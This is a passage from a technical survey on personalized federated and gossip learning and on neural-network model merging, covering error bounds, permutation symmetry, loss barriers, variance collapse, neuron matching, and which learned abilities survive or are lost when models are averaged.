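$$\text{FedAvg: } \frac{1}{N}+R^2 \qquad\qquad \text{training alone: } \frac{m}{N}$$

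where $R^2$ is the mean squared distance of the clients' best parameters from their average. No method can do better on every problem than the smaller of the two, apart from constant factors. For 100 clients with 50 examples each, training alone gives an error of order 0.02. FedAvg gives about 0.001 if $R^2 = 0.001$ and about 0.5 if $R^2 = 0.5$. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest running both and keeping the one with the lower test error.

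Constant factors can still matter. Suppose that 100 of Donahue and Kleinberg's clients each have exactly the threshold number of 10 samples. Training alone and averaging equally both give an error of 1, but if each client chooses the best balance between its own estimate and the shared average, the error is 0.505. This is nearly the largest possible gain, because with equal sample sizes in their model, the best balance can at most halve the error of the better of the other two options.

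Even, Massoulié and Scaman (2022), in *Sample Optimality and All-for-all Strategies in Personalized Federated and Collaborative Learning*, asked how many samples clients need for one of them, client $i$, to reach a target error $\varepsilon$. If all $N$ clients sample equally, the total is at least

$$T \ge \frac{C\,r^2B^2}{\varepsilon^2}\cdot\frac{N}{\mathcal{N}_i(\varepsilon)}$$

Here $C$ is a constant, $r$ and $B$ are upper bounds on the sizes of the best parameters and of the training steps' gradients, and $\mathcal{N}_i(\varepsilon)$ is the number of clients close to client $i$, including $i$ itself. A client is close if its best model's extra loss on client $i$'s data is at most a small multiple of $\varepsilon$. With ten close clients, each client needs about a tenth as many samples as client $i$ would need alone. Clients that aren't close don't reduce the number of samples needed.

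As a client aims for a lower error, fewer peers count as close. In the slope example, the peer's best model has an extra loss of 133.3 on the client's data, so it is useful only to a client that accepts an error of about that size. Even and colleagues also found that, for convex losses, averaging the gradients of all close clients equally and ignoring the rest matches their lower bound up to constant factors. By this standard, choosing the right peers matters much more than setting precise merge weights.

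Even and colleagues' rule requires the distances between clients. To test the effect of errors in these distances, they simulated 100 clients that each estimated a different probability, and added random errors to the probabilities used to compute the distances. Errors of up to 0.18 did little damage. With errors of 0.32 and 0.5, the clients still learned faster at first but ended with worse estimates. They leave open how well a client could do if it had to learn "who to learn with" from scratch.

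### When a dissimilar peer can still help

Chayti, Karimireddy and colleagues (2021), in *Linear Speedup in Personalized Collaborative Learning*, studied clients that share gradients at every training step instead of merging finished models. A gradient lists how steeply the loss changes with each parameter. If the client gives its peers' gradients a total weight of $\alpha$, and the difference from its own gradient has a bounded size, then for losses with suitable curvature its remaining error after $T$ steps is at most of order

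$$F_0\,e^{-\mu T/L}+\frac{L}{\mu^2}\cdot\frac{\tilde\sigma^2(\alpha)}{T}+\frac{\alpha^2\zeta^2}{\mu}$$

$F_0$ is the starting error, $\tilde\sigma^2(\alpha)$ is the noise in the combined gradient, $\zeta^2$ measures how much the peers' gradients differ from the client's, and $\mu$ and $L$ describe the curvature of the loss. The first two terms shrink with more training, but the last does not. It has the same form as $\alpha^2\delta^2$ in the two-model formula. If $\zeta^2$ is above zero, the best $\alpha$ and the gain from collaborating therefore both go to zero as training continues.

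Chayti and colleagues then tried to remove the bias instead of giving it less weight. In the slope example, the client's gradient is $66.7(\theta-1)$ and the peer's is $66.7(\theta+1)$. They differ by 133.3 at every value of $\theta$, so subtracting 133.3 from the peer's gradient would let the client use it as its own. Their method estimates this difference from a running average of past gradients. If the clients' losses have similar enough curvature, the bound on the client's error falls as the number of peers rises, however far apart the clients' best answers are.

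The estimate of the difference is noisy. In a simulation with one parameter and clearly different curvatures, going from one peer to ten helped a lot, but adding more barely helped. *Personalized Collaborative Learning with Affinity-Based Variance Reduction* (Zhang and Azizan, 2025) criticizes one of the theoretical results for assuming that this noise shrinks as more peers join. Each client has to estimate its own bias, so its peers' data cannot average that noise away.

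Zhang and Azizan's own method combines three gradients at each step: the client's, the average of all clients', and a correction that the client computes from its own data. For linear problems, the squared error after $t$ samples per client is of order

$$\frac{1}{t}\max\left\{\frac{1}{n},\,\delta_{\max}\right\}$$

where $n$ is the number of clients and $\delta_{\max}$, between 0 and 1, measures the largest difference between any two of them. With 20 identical clients the error is a twentieth of what a client would get alone, and at $\delta_{\max} = 0.3$ it is about a third. In the worst case it is the same as learning alone, again up to constant factors. The method does not need to know $\delta_{\max}$ in advance. It does need to know how the clients' input distributions relate if these differ, and it has to communicate after every sample.

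The method was tested on 10 users who each judged handwritten characters by their own mix of two criteria, whether the character was a digit and whether it was a curved letter. Across four levels of disagreement between users, it had a lower test error than both FedAvg and training alone, except at complete agreement, where it matched FedAvg.

Zhang and Azizan also show that a client can gain as much as if all clients were identical even when every peer differs from it, provided that the peers' differences cancel out. Suppose the client's true slope is 1, two peers have true slopes of 3 and −1, and each estimate has a variance of 1. Merging with either peer alone at the best weight lowers the client's error only to 0.83, but averaging all three equally gives an unbiased estimate with an error of 0.33. This is consistent with the lower bound of Even and colleagues, which applies to the hardest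 problem consistent with the distances between clients, because those distances don't include the directions in which peers differ. A similarity score computed for one peer at a time also lacks this information, so it would give both of these peers a low merge weight.

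## Why averaging neural networks can erase what both had learned

When the loss is convex, averaging with a peer can raise a client's loss only if the peer's model is worse. This guarantee does not hold for neural networks, where the average of two models can be useless even if both are perfect on the same data.

Two hidden units are enough to show this. A hidden unit is a number that a network computes on the way from input to output. Here, the network computes each unit by multiplying the input by an incoming parameter and replacing a negative result with zero. It then multiplies each unit by an outgoing parameter and adds the results to get the output. Suppose a courier's depot lies on an east-west road. The network receives the position $x$ of an address, in kilometres east of the depot (negative to the west), and should return the distance to the depot.

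In network A, unit 1 has an incoming parameter of 1 and responds to eastern addresses, and unit 2 has an incoming parameter of −1 and responds to western ones. Network B has the same two units in the opposite order. All outgoing parameters in both networks are 1.

| Network | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output at $x = 4$ | Output at $x = -3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 4 | 3 |
| B | −1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
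| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Networks A and B agreed on every address and made no errors, but the merged network returns 0 for every address because it averages A's eastern unit with B's western one.

### Permutation symmetry

Reordering the hidden units of a layer doesn't change a network's outputs, as long as each unit keeps its own incoming and outgoing parameters. This property is called permutation symmetry. Let $W_\ell$ be the table of parameters leading into layer $\ell$, with one row per unit, and $b_\ell$ the constants that the units add. If $P$ is a matrix that reorders rows, the following change leaves every output the same:

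$$W'_\ell = PW_\ell, \qquad b'_\ell = Pb_\ell, \qquad W'_{\ell+1} = W_{\ell+1}P^{\top}$$

The last equation reorders the next layer's incoming parameters to match. In the courier example, $P$ swaps two rows.

The number of possible orders of a network's units grows extremely fast with its size. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gives about $10^{3498}$ for a small network with three layers of 512 units, and $10^{55109}$ for ResNet50, a standard image classifier. Training normally starts from random parameters, and the data favour no particular order, so two networks with separate random starts will almost certainly order their units differently, even if they learn the same features.

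### Loss barriers

The loss barrier between two models is the largest amount by which the loss of a merged model exceeds the weighted mean of the original losses. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, use this definition:

$$B(\theta_i,\theta_j)=\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\Big[L\big((1-\alpha)\theta_i+\alpha\theta_j\big)-(1-\alpha)L(\theta_i)-\alpha L(\theta_j)\Big]$$

With a convex loss the barrier is always zero. In the courier example, suppose positions are spread evenly between −10 and 10 and the loss is the mean squared error. Since both original networks have a loss of zero, the merged loss is itself the height above the weighted mean:

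| Merge weight of B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0 | 1.33 | 8.3 | 33.3 | 8.3 | 0 |

The barrier is 33.3. A could adopt B's model outright without doing worse, and only mixing the two is harmful. Giving B a small merge weight limits the damage, but then A gains nothing from B.

A merge can harm a client whose peer has different data even when the barrier is zero. In the slope example, where the two clients' labels conflicted, equal averaging also gave the client a loss of 33.3, but the barrier is zero because that loss is below 66.7, the weighted mean of the two models' losses. The barrier measures only how far the merged model's loss rises above that mean, so a client can be harmed by conflicting data, a barrier, or both.

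### A collapse with identical data

*Coordination-free Decentralised Federated Learning on Complex Networks* (Valerio, Boldrini and colleagues, 2023) examined the effect of different starting points alone. Each of 100 nodes trained a small neural network from its own random parameters on identically distributed images of handwritten digits. A few nodes had many neighbours and most had few. In each round, a node averaged its neighbours' models and trained the result on its own data.

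After the first local training, all nodes had almost the same accuracy. After the first merge, accuracy collapsed, and Valerio and colleagues describe the nodes' earlier knowledge as almost completely destroyed. Accuracy then rose over the following rounds until it nearly matched that of FedAvg, where all nodes started from the same parameters.

So a merge can erase knowledge even when the data don't differ and each neighbour's model is about as good as the node's own. A node that had tested those models on its own data before merging would have found nothing wrong.

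Valerio and colleagues attribute the collapse to permutation symmetry. They did not test this by reordering the units, but the explanation is consistent with the recovery. They describe the first merge as a synchronization that brings the nodes' models closer, so later merges average parameters that mostly play the same role. This would also explain why Pranav and Moura's devices learned more slowly from different starting points but did not end up less accurate. A single collapse matters little in a long training run, but a node that keeps meeting new, separately trained peers could lose its progress each time. To avoid this, Valerio and colleagues proposed DecDiff, a rule that limits how far a node moves towards a distant average.

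They also expect the collapse to be much worse when the networks are trained on different data. One likely reason is that clients with different data need different features, so some units in one network have no counterpart in the other, however the units are reordered.

### Why the signal fades in an averaged network

Averaging two networks can erase what they learned even after their units are put in the same order, because matched units are not identical. Jordan and colleagues found that averaged networks suffer from variance collapse, in which the hidden units respond less and less to differences between inputs. By the last layers, each unit returns nearly the same value for every input, so the network can't tell inputs apart.

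The arithmetic for the first layer is exact. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the values of two matched units before negative results become zero, as the input varies. If both have variance $V$ and their correlation is $\rho$, the merged unit has variance

$$\big[(1-\alpha)^2+\alpha^2+2\alpha(1-\alpha)\rho\big]\,V$$

Jordan and colleagues report a typical correlation of about 0.4 for matched units in separately trained networks. Equal averaging then leaves 70% of the variance:

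| Correlation | Variance left at merge weight 0.5 | Variance left at merge weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 70% | 89% |
| 0 | 50% | 82% |
| −1 | 0% | 64% |

The last row is the courier example, where A's unit 1 computes $x$ and B's computes $-x$. Averaging with more peers reduces the variance further. An equal average of ten models whose units all have a correlation of 0.4 with each other keeps 46% of the variance.

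The formula doesn't strictly apply to deeper layers, but Jordan and colleagues expected the loss of variance to compound from layer to layer, and they measured this. If each of ten layers kept 70% of the variance, less than 3% would be left, compared with about 32% if each kept 89%. In an averaged 35-layer network for handwritten digits, the variance in the last layer was close to zero. In two larger image classifiers, it had fallen to less than a tenth by the final layers.

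Their remedy, also named REPAIR, rescales and shifts each unit so that its mean and standard deviation equal the weighted averages of those in the original networks. A unit that has kept 70% of its variance has 84% of its standard deviation, so REPAIR multiplies its value by about 1.2. The right factors in deeper layers depend on the corrections made in earlier layers, so the method finds them by running about 5,000 training examples through the merged network. The corrections change the network's parameters but not its architecture.

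For two matched ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10, the correction raised the accuracy of the equal average from 66.0% to 94.1%, compared with 95.5% for the original networks. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photos, it raised the accuracy of the average of two matched ResNet50 networks from under 1% to 56.5%, which is still about 20 percentage points below the originals.

Rescaling can help even without matching. In *Harmony in Diversity* (2024), plain averages of separately trained image classifiers did no better than random guessing, but with REPAIR the widest networks passed 70% on CIFAR-10. The averaged parameters must have contained much usable information that the fading signal had hidden. A client's low accuracy right after a merge may therefore greatly overstate how much its model has lost.

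The type of normalization, which keeps a network's internal values on a steady scale, also matters. Batch normalization, the usual type in image classifiers, relies on means and variances stored during training, which no longer fit after a merge. Layer normalization recomputes the scale for every input, which may stop the losses from compounding. Jordan and colleagues averaged matched networks with each type of normalization. Before any correction, the merged network with layer normalization scored 90.3% on CIFAR-10, and the one with batch normalization scored 32.3%. After REPAIR, they scored 93.2% and 94.4%.

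### Matching units before averaging

Neuron matching reorders the units of one network to resemble those of the other before averaging. Ainsworth and colleagues compared three ways of finding the order:

- Activation matching runs the same inputs through both networks and pairs the units that respond most similarly.
- Parameter matching compares the parameters themselves and needs no data.
- The third method learns the order by training it to lower the merged model's loss, which gives the best results but takes far more computation.

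Parameter matching reorders one network's units to maximize the sum of products of corresponding parameters, which also minimizes the distance between the networks. In the courier example, the incoming parameters contribute $1\times(-1)+(-1)\times 1=-2$ in the original order, and the outgoing ones contribute 2, for a total of 0. Swapping B's units raises the total to $2+2=4$, so the method swaps them. A and B are then identical, and averaging them loses nothing.

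In a deeper network, reordering one layer's neurons changes the best order for the next layer. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the best combination is computationally intractable in general, so their method improves one layer at a time, holding the others fixed, until no layer's order changes. The method runs in seconds to minutes. It removed the barrier between separately trained networks on handwritten digits, and also on CIFAR-10 if the networks were wide enough. On ImageNet, it reduced the barrier by 67%.

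Two of their findings limit the use of matching in decentralized learning. A barrier remained between narrow networks even after matching, and phones are likely to hold small models. The researchers also failed to find an ordering of neurons that removed the barrier early in training, when the networks had learned little. Clients that start from different initial weights would meet their first peers at that stage.

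In *How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?* (2025), larger training steps made two separately initialized networks easier to match because training ended in a broader region of low loss.

Merging several models at once is harder than merging two. The version of Git Re-Basin for many models reorders the neurons of each model to resemble the average of the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that this average may be useless, since the models being averaged don't match yet. The paper instead merges the models in pairs, then merges the results in pairs, and so on. Crisostomi maps all the models to one common order, so no single model has to serve as the reference.

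### How well the repairs work with different data

Ainsworth and colleagues split the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into two halves. They trained one network on 80% of the images in the first half and 20% of those in the second, and another network on the rest. After matching, a merged network had a lower loss on the combined test data than either original, though not a higher accuracy. Jordan and colleagues repeated the experiment with REPAIR and standard batch normalization. Their best loss was 1.30, compared with 1.73 in the original study. Both results used a merge weight of 0.3 for one of the networks. Jordan and colleagues credit part of the improvement to the better architecture.

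This is a mild test because both networks saw every class. It also measures the loss on all classes together, not on each client's own mix of classes.

Sharma, Roy and Dziugaite (2024), in *The Non-Local Model Merging Problem*, ran a harder test. They trained two copies of an image classifier separately on ImageNet, then fine-tuned them into specialists for tasks as different as satellite images, food and tissue samples. Each merge combined equal numbers of specialists from the two copies. The scores below are the merged model's accuracy as a share of each specialist's, averaged over tasks, with equal merge weights:

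| Starting point and correction | 4 tasks | 8 tasks | 12 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate starts, matching only | 43% | 35% | 30% |
| Separate starts, matching and REPAIR | 56% | 30% | 7% |
| Separate starts, matching and task-specific rescaling | 77% | 67% | 55% |
| Shared start, no correction | 71% | 59% | 54% |
| Shared start, task-specific rescaling | 89% | 82% | 73% |

REPAIR helped when four tasks were merged but did great damage with twelve. It computes one set of corrections from a mixture of all the tasks' data, and Sharma and colleagues found that the variance in the merged network then grew far too large instead of too small. Their own method rescales the merged network separately for each task to match that task's specialist. Average accuracy also hides large differences between tasks. With task-specific rescaling, the worst-off task kept 60% of its specialist's accuracy when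 four tasks were merged and 19% when twelve were.

Task-specific rescaling requires knowing which task each input comes from. This is a drawback for a general-purpose model but not for a client that will use the merged model only on its own distribution. The method also requires the client's own model and examples, which the client already has. Sharma and colleagues did not test this use, but their results suggest that a client should rescale a merged model to fit its own data before judging how much the merge has reduced performance.

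Researchers still combine the two remedies, matching and recomputed normalization statistics. *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening* (2026) notes that variance collapse can persist after matching. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) recomputes the stored statistics of merged models that use batch normalization, with a pass over the training data. *Vanishing Feature* (2024) reports that a gap often remains between merged and original models even then.

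### How a little communication keeps models mergeable

Zhu and colleagues merged 32 models at the end of training, and the models averaged well. By the reasoning above, this should be rare in gossip learning when clients have different data and separate starts, because there is no matching step. Further experiments by the same researchers show that the result depends on a little communication during training.

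ResNet18 networks and CLIP, a pre-trained image model, were trained on standard photo datasets. Each client had 4,096 images and trained for 300 rounds of 100 batches, with about 60 exchanges over the whole run.

The researchers first tested when communication helps most. They divided training into ten equal windows and let all 16 clients fully average their models in one of them, with only occasional exchanges in the others. Later windows gave better final accuracy. The single merge at the end is the extreme case, with full averaging in only one round.

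To find out whether the end of training was special, they averaged all the clients' models in every round and tested the result without giving it to the clients. When the clients communicated occasionally, the averaged model was more accurate than the individual models throughout training, but its accuracy stayed near zero without any communication. The individual models were about equally accurate in both cases, so one could not tell from their accuracy whether they could be merged.

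The gain from the final merge also appeared with 16 or 32 clients, two training algorithms, different datasets and levels of unevenness, and several patterns of connections between clients. Most runs used different random starts, but the result also held with a shared pre-trained start. Five rounds of averaging with a fixed set of neighbours came close to a simultaneous merge of all models, and one round helped a lot. By Zhu and colleagues' communication formula, each client sends the equivalent of about 62 models over the run, compared with 600 if all clients averaged in every round.

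Zhu and colleagues call a set of models mergeable if some choice of merge weights gives the merged model a loss no higher than the weighted mean of the individual losses. Every set of models meets this definition as written, because one can give a single model a merge weight of 1 and the others 0. The experiments use equal merge weights, which is a stricter test.

### Why exchanges would have this effect

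The explanation that Zhu and colleagues offer is about distance. Let $\Xi^2$ be the mean squared distance between the clients' parameters and their average. Local training on different data pushes the clients apart, and each exchange pulls them together. The researchers derive the bound

$$\mathbb{E}[\Xi^2]\le\frac{24(1-p)\,\eta^2}{p^2}\,(\phi^2+\sigma^2)$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the training steps, $\phi$ and $\sigma$ bound the gradients and their noise, and $p$ is the share of the squared distance that communication removes on average per step. The factor $(1-p)/p^2$ is 0 when all clients average fully at every step, 2 at $p=0.5$ and 90 at $p=0.1$. It goes to infinity as $p$ goes to zero, which is the case of no communication.

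They also prove that the average of the clients' models can improve as fast as if the clients had pooled their gradients at every step. Some distance between clients can even help, because the average then reflects the loss over a small region instead of at one point. The benefit grows with $\Xi^2$ and the remaining error with $\Xi^3$, so the benefit outweighs the error only while the clients are close enough together. As training nears a solution and the gradients shrink, the permitted distance shrinks too, which would explain why communicating late in training helped more.

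The researchers also plotted the combined-data loss of mixtures of 16 clients' models, and the result is consistent with this. The individual models lay on a ring of high loss around a central region of low loss. Each model had drifted from the centre in its own direction, and averaging cancelled much of the drift, just as two peers with true slopes of 3 and −1 can help a client whose true slope is 1 because their slopes average to 1.

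The theory only partly explains the experiments. The main theorem requires all clients to start from the same parameters, but most of the experiments used different ones. The theory also requires every step that lowers the loss to make the loss surface more sharply curved. Researchers often observe this, but it need not hold everywhere. The bound is also probably too loose to show that the clients were close. In the experiments, a client met a peer about once every 500 batches. If each meeting halves the squared distance, $p$ is about 0.001 per step and the factor in the bound is about a million.

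Permutation symmetry may account for part of the effect. Early exchanges could have given the clients a common unit order, as the first merge seems to have done for Valerio and colleagues' nodes, and without any exchanges the orders would have stayed different. But permutation symmetry can't explain the whole effect, because Zhu and colleagues report that models trained without communication also merged poorly when they all started as copies of the pre-trained CLIP model. Those copies began with the same unit order, so 30,000 batches of separate training on very different data were enough to make them too different to merge well.

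### What a shared starting point changes

When two models start from the same parameters, unit 1 in one network starts out identical to unit 1 in the other. If both courier networks had started with incoming parameters of 0.5 and −0.5, training would have taken both to 1 and −1, and their average would have been perfect. In FedAvg, the server sends all clients the same model every round, so they always have this advantage. Clients that learn by gossip have it only if they agree on a starting model beforehand, and Valerio and colleagues consider such agreement unrealistic in large networks where devices come and go.

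Starting from the same random parameters may not be enough for networks to average well. Sharma and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which Jonathan Frankle and others copied a network at different points in training, then continued training the copies on the same data in different random orders. Copies made after a certain point early in training had no barrier between them, but copies made at the very start did in most large networks. It is therefore best to share a model after some training, as people do when they fine-tune the same pre-trained model.

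How well the shared starting model is trained also matters. Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned specialists from two starting models with the same architecture, one trained on 1.2 million images and the other on 14 million, then merged specialists that came from the same starting model. With twelve tasks, plain averaging kept 32% of the specialists' accuracy for the weaker starting model and 89% for the stronger one. They also found a barrier between the weaker starting model and its fine-tuned versions, so fine-tuning had moved those specialists out of the region where averaging works.

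When models share a good starting point, most of the remaining problem is interference between tasks. Crisostomi's thesis mainly uses matching to merge models trained on the same task from different starting points. For models trained on different tasks from the same starting point, it mainly reduces the interference between their weight changes.

### Transferring knowledge without averaging it

When models have drifted too far apart to average, another option is to use them as teachers to train the merged model. *Domain-Adaptive Model Merging Across Disconnected Modes* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this without access to any client's data. Its method, DMM, starts with models fine-tuned from a common network on different data and merges the similar ones in the usual way. It scores each model's distance from the merged model by its parameters and stored normalization statistics, then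 treats models above a threshold as divergent and uses them as teachers.

The method first combines the stored statistics in a way that accounts for the difference between the two models' means, which plain averaging of the variances ignores. Suppose a unit has a mean of 0 in one model and 4 in the other, with a variance of 1 in each. For equal amounts of data, the combined mean is 2 and the combined variance is $1+2^2=5$, because each model's mean is 2 away from the combined mean. Plain averaging would give a variance of 1.

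DMM then creates artificial images by adjusting inputs until the values they produce inside the network have the combined means and variances. Finally, it trains the merged model to reproduce a divergent model's outputs on the images where the divergent model is confident and the merged model is unsure.

Liu and colleagues split each dataset into ten parts, using a parameter that makes the parts more uneven as it falls. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was:

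| Method | 1.0 (mild) | 0.1 | 0.01 (extreme) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 78.3% | 56.3% | 36.8% |
| FedAvg with DMM | 82.3% | 65.9% | 53.7% |
| Git Re-Basin | 55.9% | 43.1% | 32.0% |

DMM's gain grew from 4 to 17 percentage points as the data became more uneven. The gain was about 4 points on CIFAR-100 at the extreme setting and about 8 points on a dataset of photos and text from real crises. Git Re-Basin scored below FedAvg in all the CIFAR tests. If the models started from the same weights, as the method's description implies, Git Re-Basin had few misordered neurons to realign.

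In an ablation at the extreme setting on CIFAR-10, combining the statistics properly raised FedAvg's accuracy from 36.8% to 39.0%. Training on the artificial images, without any teaching by the divergent models, raised it to 50.4%, and the teaching added the final 3.3 points. Most of the gain therefore came from further training, and only a small part from knowledge that the divergent models alone could supply. These scores cover all classes together, so the benefit to each client on its own data remains unclear.

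## Which knowledge survives a merge and which is lost

When two models start from the same trained parameters, their units stay in the same order and their average usually works. But a working average can still lack abilities that one of the models had. The common claim is that averaging keeps shared knowledge (abilities that all the merged models have) and loses unshared knowledge (abilities that only some of them have).

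Simple arithmetic suggests why. Let $\theta_0$ be the common starting point and $\tau_i$ the change that further training made to model $i$'s parameters. Because the merge weights add up to 1, the merged model is

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \alpha_1\tau_1 + \alpha_2\tau_2 + \dots + \alpha_m\tau_m$$

Suppose further training raised one parameter by 0.6 in all six models, because they all needed it for the same task, and raised another parameter by 0.6 in only one of them. An equal average keeps the full 0.6 increase in the first parameter but only 0.1 in the second. We need experiments to find out how much of an ability is left when a sixth of the underlying change remains.

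### Shortcuts planted in a language model

Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023), in *Fuse to Forget*, gave models abilities that were easy to test separately. They fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. In about a sixth of the training sentences, they inserted artificial words and set the label by a rule about those words, such as the order of two of them. These rules are shortcuts, because they let a model find the label without using the review. The researchers trained each model until it correctly labeled more than 95% of the test sentences that followed its rule.

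Zaman and colleagues merged pairs of models at merge weights from 0 to 1. Every model could judge sentiment, and each had also learned a shortcut of its own. Sentiment accuracy held up at every weight, but both shortcuts had disappeared by about the midpoint. In another pair, the models shared one rule and each had also learned a separate rule. The shared rule survived the merge with a small drop in performance, while the other two were lost.

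They also merged a shortcut model with a randomly initialized model, scaled to be about as far from the original BERT as a fine-tuned model is. As the random model's merge weight grew, accuracy on both sentiment and the shortcut fell to chance. So merging can damage a model even when its peer has no competing knowledge. The distance between the models can't explain the damage alone, since fine-tuned peers at a similar distance left sentiment intact.

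An equal average of six models, each with a different shortcut, scored about chance on all six shortcuts. On ordinary reviews it did slightly but significantly better than the individual models. A single model trained on all six datasets together kept most of the shortcuts, so one BERT can hold them at the same time, and averaging removed them.

Zaman and colleagues then estimated how strongly each ability depends on each parameter, and compared the patterns between models. A score of 1 means that two models rely on the same parameters, and 0 means that they share none. Sentiment scored 0.81 and 0.77 in two pairs of models, while the unshared shortcuts scored 0.69 and 0.68. This fits the arithmetic above, but the gap is modest and comes from only 200 test sentences. The parameters behind the shortcuts still overlapped a good deal, so the models' changes may have conflicted as well as shrunk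 when merged.

A good test score can be misleading. In one pair of models, the shortcuts were related, so the model with the broader rule also passed the test for the narrower one. Both models scored perfectly on that test, but Zaman and colleagues found a point between them where accuracy on the shortcut tests dropped, which they interpret as one rule replacing the other. A client that tests a peer's model on its own data could miss the same problem, because the two models may get the right answers in different ways.

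They generally expect a merged model's score on any test to lie between the lowest and highest scores of the original models. This gives a precise prediction for shared knowledge, where the original scores are close together, but for unshared knowledge the range is so wide that nearly any result would fit. The rule fails when there is a loss barrier, as with the two perfect courier networks whose average always returned 0.

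### When forgetting is useful

Zaman and colleagues present the loss of unshared knowledge as an advantage. They trained two classifiers on tweets, one with data that linked the label to the writer's age and the other with data that linked it to the writer's gender. Merging them cut the difference in predictions between age groups from 0.185 to 0.063 and between genders from 0.122 to 0.047, while accuracy fell by about half a percentage point. The same arithmetic applies when the unshared knowledge is a skill that one client needs rather than a bias.

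They also measured how well merged models remember individual texts. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-2, another language model, on news articles, some of which were shared by all copies. In the table, 1 means a model has memorized the articles no better than the original GPT-2, and lower values mean more memorization.

| Model | Articles that one copy trained on | Articles that all copies trained on |
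|---|---|---|
| Single copy | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Average of two | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Average of three | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Average of four | 0.76 | 0.24 |

Memorization of the unshared articles faded gradually as each copy's merge weight fell from 1 to 0.25, and about 30% of the effect remained in the average of four copies. The shortcuts disappeared much more completely. One likely reason is that memorization was measured with a continuous score, while the shortcuts were measured by accuracy, which only counts whether an answer is right.

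### Coloured patches on photos

Hess, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2025), in *Forgetting of Task-Specific Knowledge in Model Merging-Based Continual Learning*, found the same pattern in image classifiers. They trained a network on CIFAR-100 to 61.3% accuracy, then continued training separate copies on the same photos with a small patch added to half of them. One copy was trained with a colour patch in one corner, and the other with a patch of black and white noise in the opposite corner. Each of the 100 classes had its own hue and its own noise pattern, so the patch alone was enough to identify the class. Each model's accuracy was above 98.5% when its own patch was present.

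Hess and colleagues trained the models in two ways. In parallel training, two copies of the starting model each learned one patch. In successive training, a single model learned the colour patch and then the noise patch, and the merge combined its states after the two stages. The table gives the merged model's accuracy, averaged over three runs:

| Merge weight of noise-patch model | Colour patch, parallel | Colour patch, successive | No patch, parallel | No patch, successive |
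|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.6% | 98.6% | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| 0.1 | 96.3% | 97.2% | 61.0% | 61.5% |
| 0.3 | 79.0% | 90.9% | 60.9% | 62.0% |
| 0.5 | 64.96% | 79.74% | 60.93% | 62.40% |
| 0.7 | 61.6% | 71.1% | 61.2% | 62.69% |
| 1 | 59.4% | 65.0% | 60.8% | 62.1% |

The colour patch originally raised accuracy by about 38 percentage points over photos without a patch. An equal merge of the parallel models reduced this gain to only 4 points, while a merge weight of 0.1 preserved about 94% of it. Accuracy on plain photos, which both models had learned to classify, hardly changed.

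Merging reduced accuracy even more with the noise patch. When the colour-patch model had a merge weight of 0.3 in the parallel setting, accuracy with the noise patch fell from 99.7% to 65.5%. Accuracy with the colour patch was 79.0% when the other model had the same merge weight. A merge weight that protects one of a client's abilities may therefore not protect another.

When both models had learned the same colour patch, an equal merge kept 96.71% accuracy for parallel models and 98.91% for successive ones. The slight drop for the parallel models suggests they had learned the same ability with somewhat different parameters.

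Successive training also had a small benefit for plain photos, where the best merge reached 62.69%, above both of its source models. It preserved more of the colour patch too, but learning the noise patch had already erased most of the model's ability to read the colour patch, which is catastrophic forgetting in its original sense. Accuracy with the colour patch fell from 98.6% to 65.0%, and an equal merge with the earlier state raised it only to 79.74%. The merged model did not read both patches well at any merge weight. At 0.7, for example, it scored 71.1% with the colour patch and 73.6% with the noise patch.

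Reversing the order of the patches gave similar results. In another version, the starting model and the two later stages each used a different third of the photos. Equal merging lowered accuracy with the colour patch from about 91% to 54.7% for parallel models and 75.0% for successive ones. Accuracy on plain photos rose slightly for the parallel models and more for the successive ones, from 42.3% and 45.6% to as much as 47.0%. Merging therefore combined what the models had learned from different photos of the same classes, but reduced their ability to read the patch.

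These are artificial abilities in a small network, and Hess and colleagues expect that larger models may keep more. *MeMo* (2026) offers some support for this. It trained language models on separate collections of text so that another language model could consult them. One of its merging methods, TIES, drops small parameter changes and resolves conflicts over the direction of the rest. The merged model trailed a model retrained on all the text by 11.0% or 19.1%, depending on which language model consulted it, but still beat the tested systems that look up passages in the text, so much of the unshared knowledge survived. *MeMo* also argues that merging avoids the interference behind ordinary catastrophic forgetting, because no model trains on another's text. But the parallel models of Hess and colleagues didn't train on each other's patches either, and they still lost the patches in the merge.

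### Why a class can disappear suddenly

The parameters of a merged model change smoothly with the merge weight, but its predictions can change abruptly. A classifier predicts the class with the highest score, so it is correct when the class margin, the score of the right class minus the highest score of any other class, is positive.

As an illustration, suppose a client and a peer have identical layers up to the output layer, so both compute the same features for a photo of a ship. The client's output layer favours "ship" over "truck" by 4. The peer has no ships in its data, and its output layer disfavours "ship" by 6. Scores are weighted sums of the features, so averaging the output layers averages the scores exactly. If the peer's merge weight is $\alpha$, the merged margin is

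$$4(1-\alpha) - 6\alpha = 4 - 10\alpha$$

The merged model recognizes the ship only if $\alpha$ is below 0.4. With just these two classes, the numbers are:

| Peer's merge weight | Margin | Probability given to "ship" | Loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 98% | 0.02 | ship |
| 0.2 | 2 | 88% | 0.13 | ship |
| 0.35 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.47 | ship |
| 0.45 | −0.5 | 38% | 0.97 | truck |
| 0.6 | −2 | 12% | 2.13 | truck |

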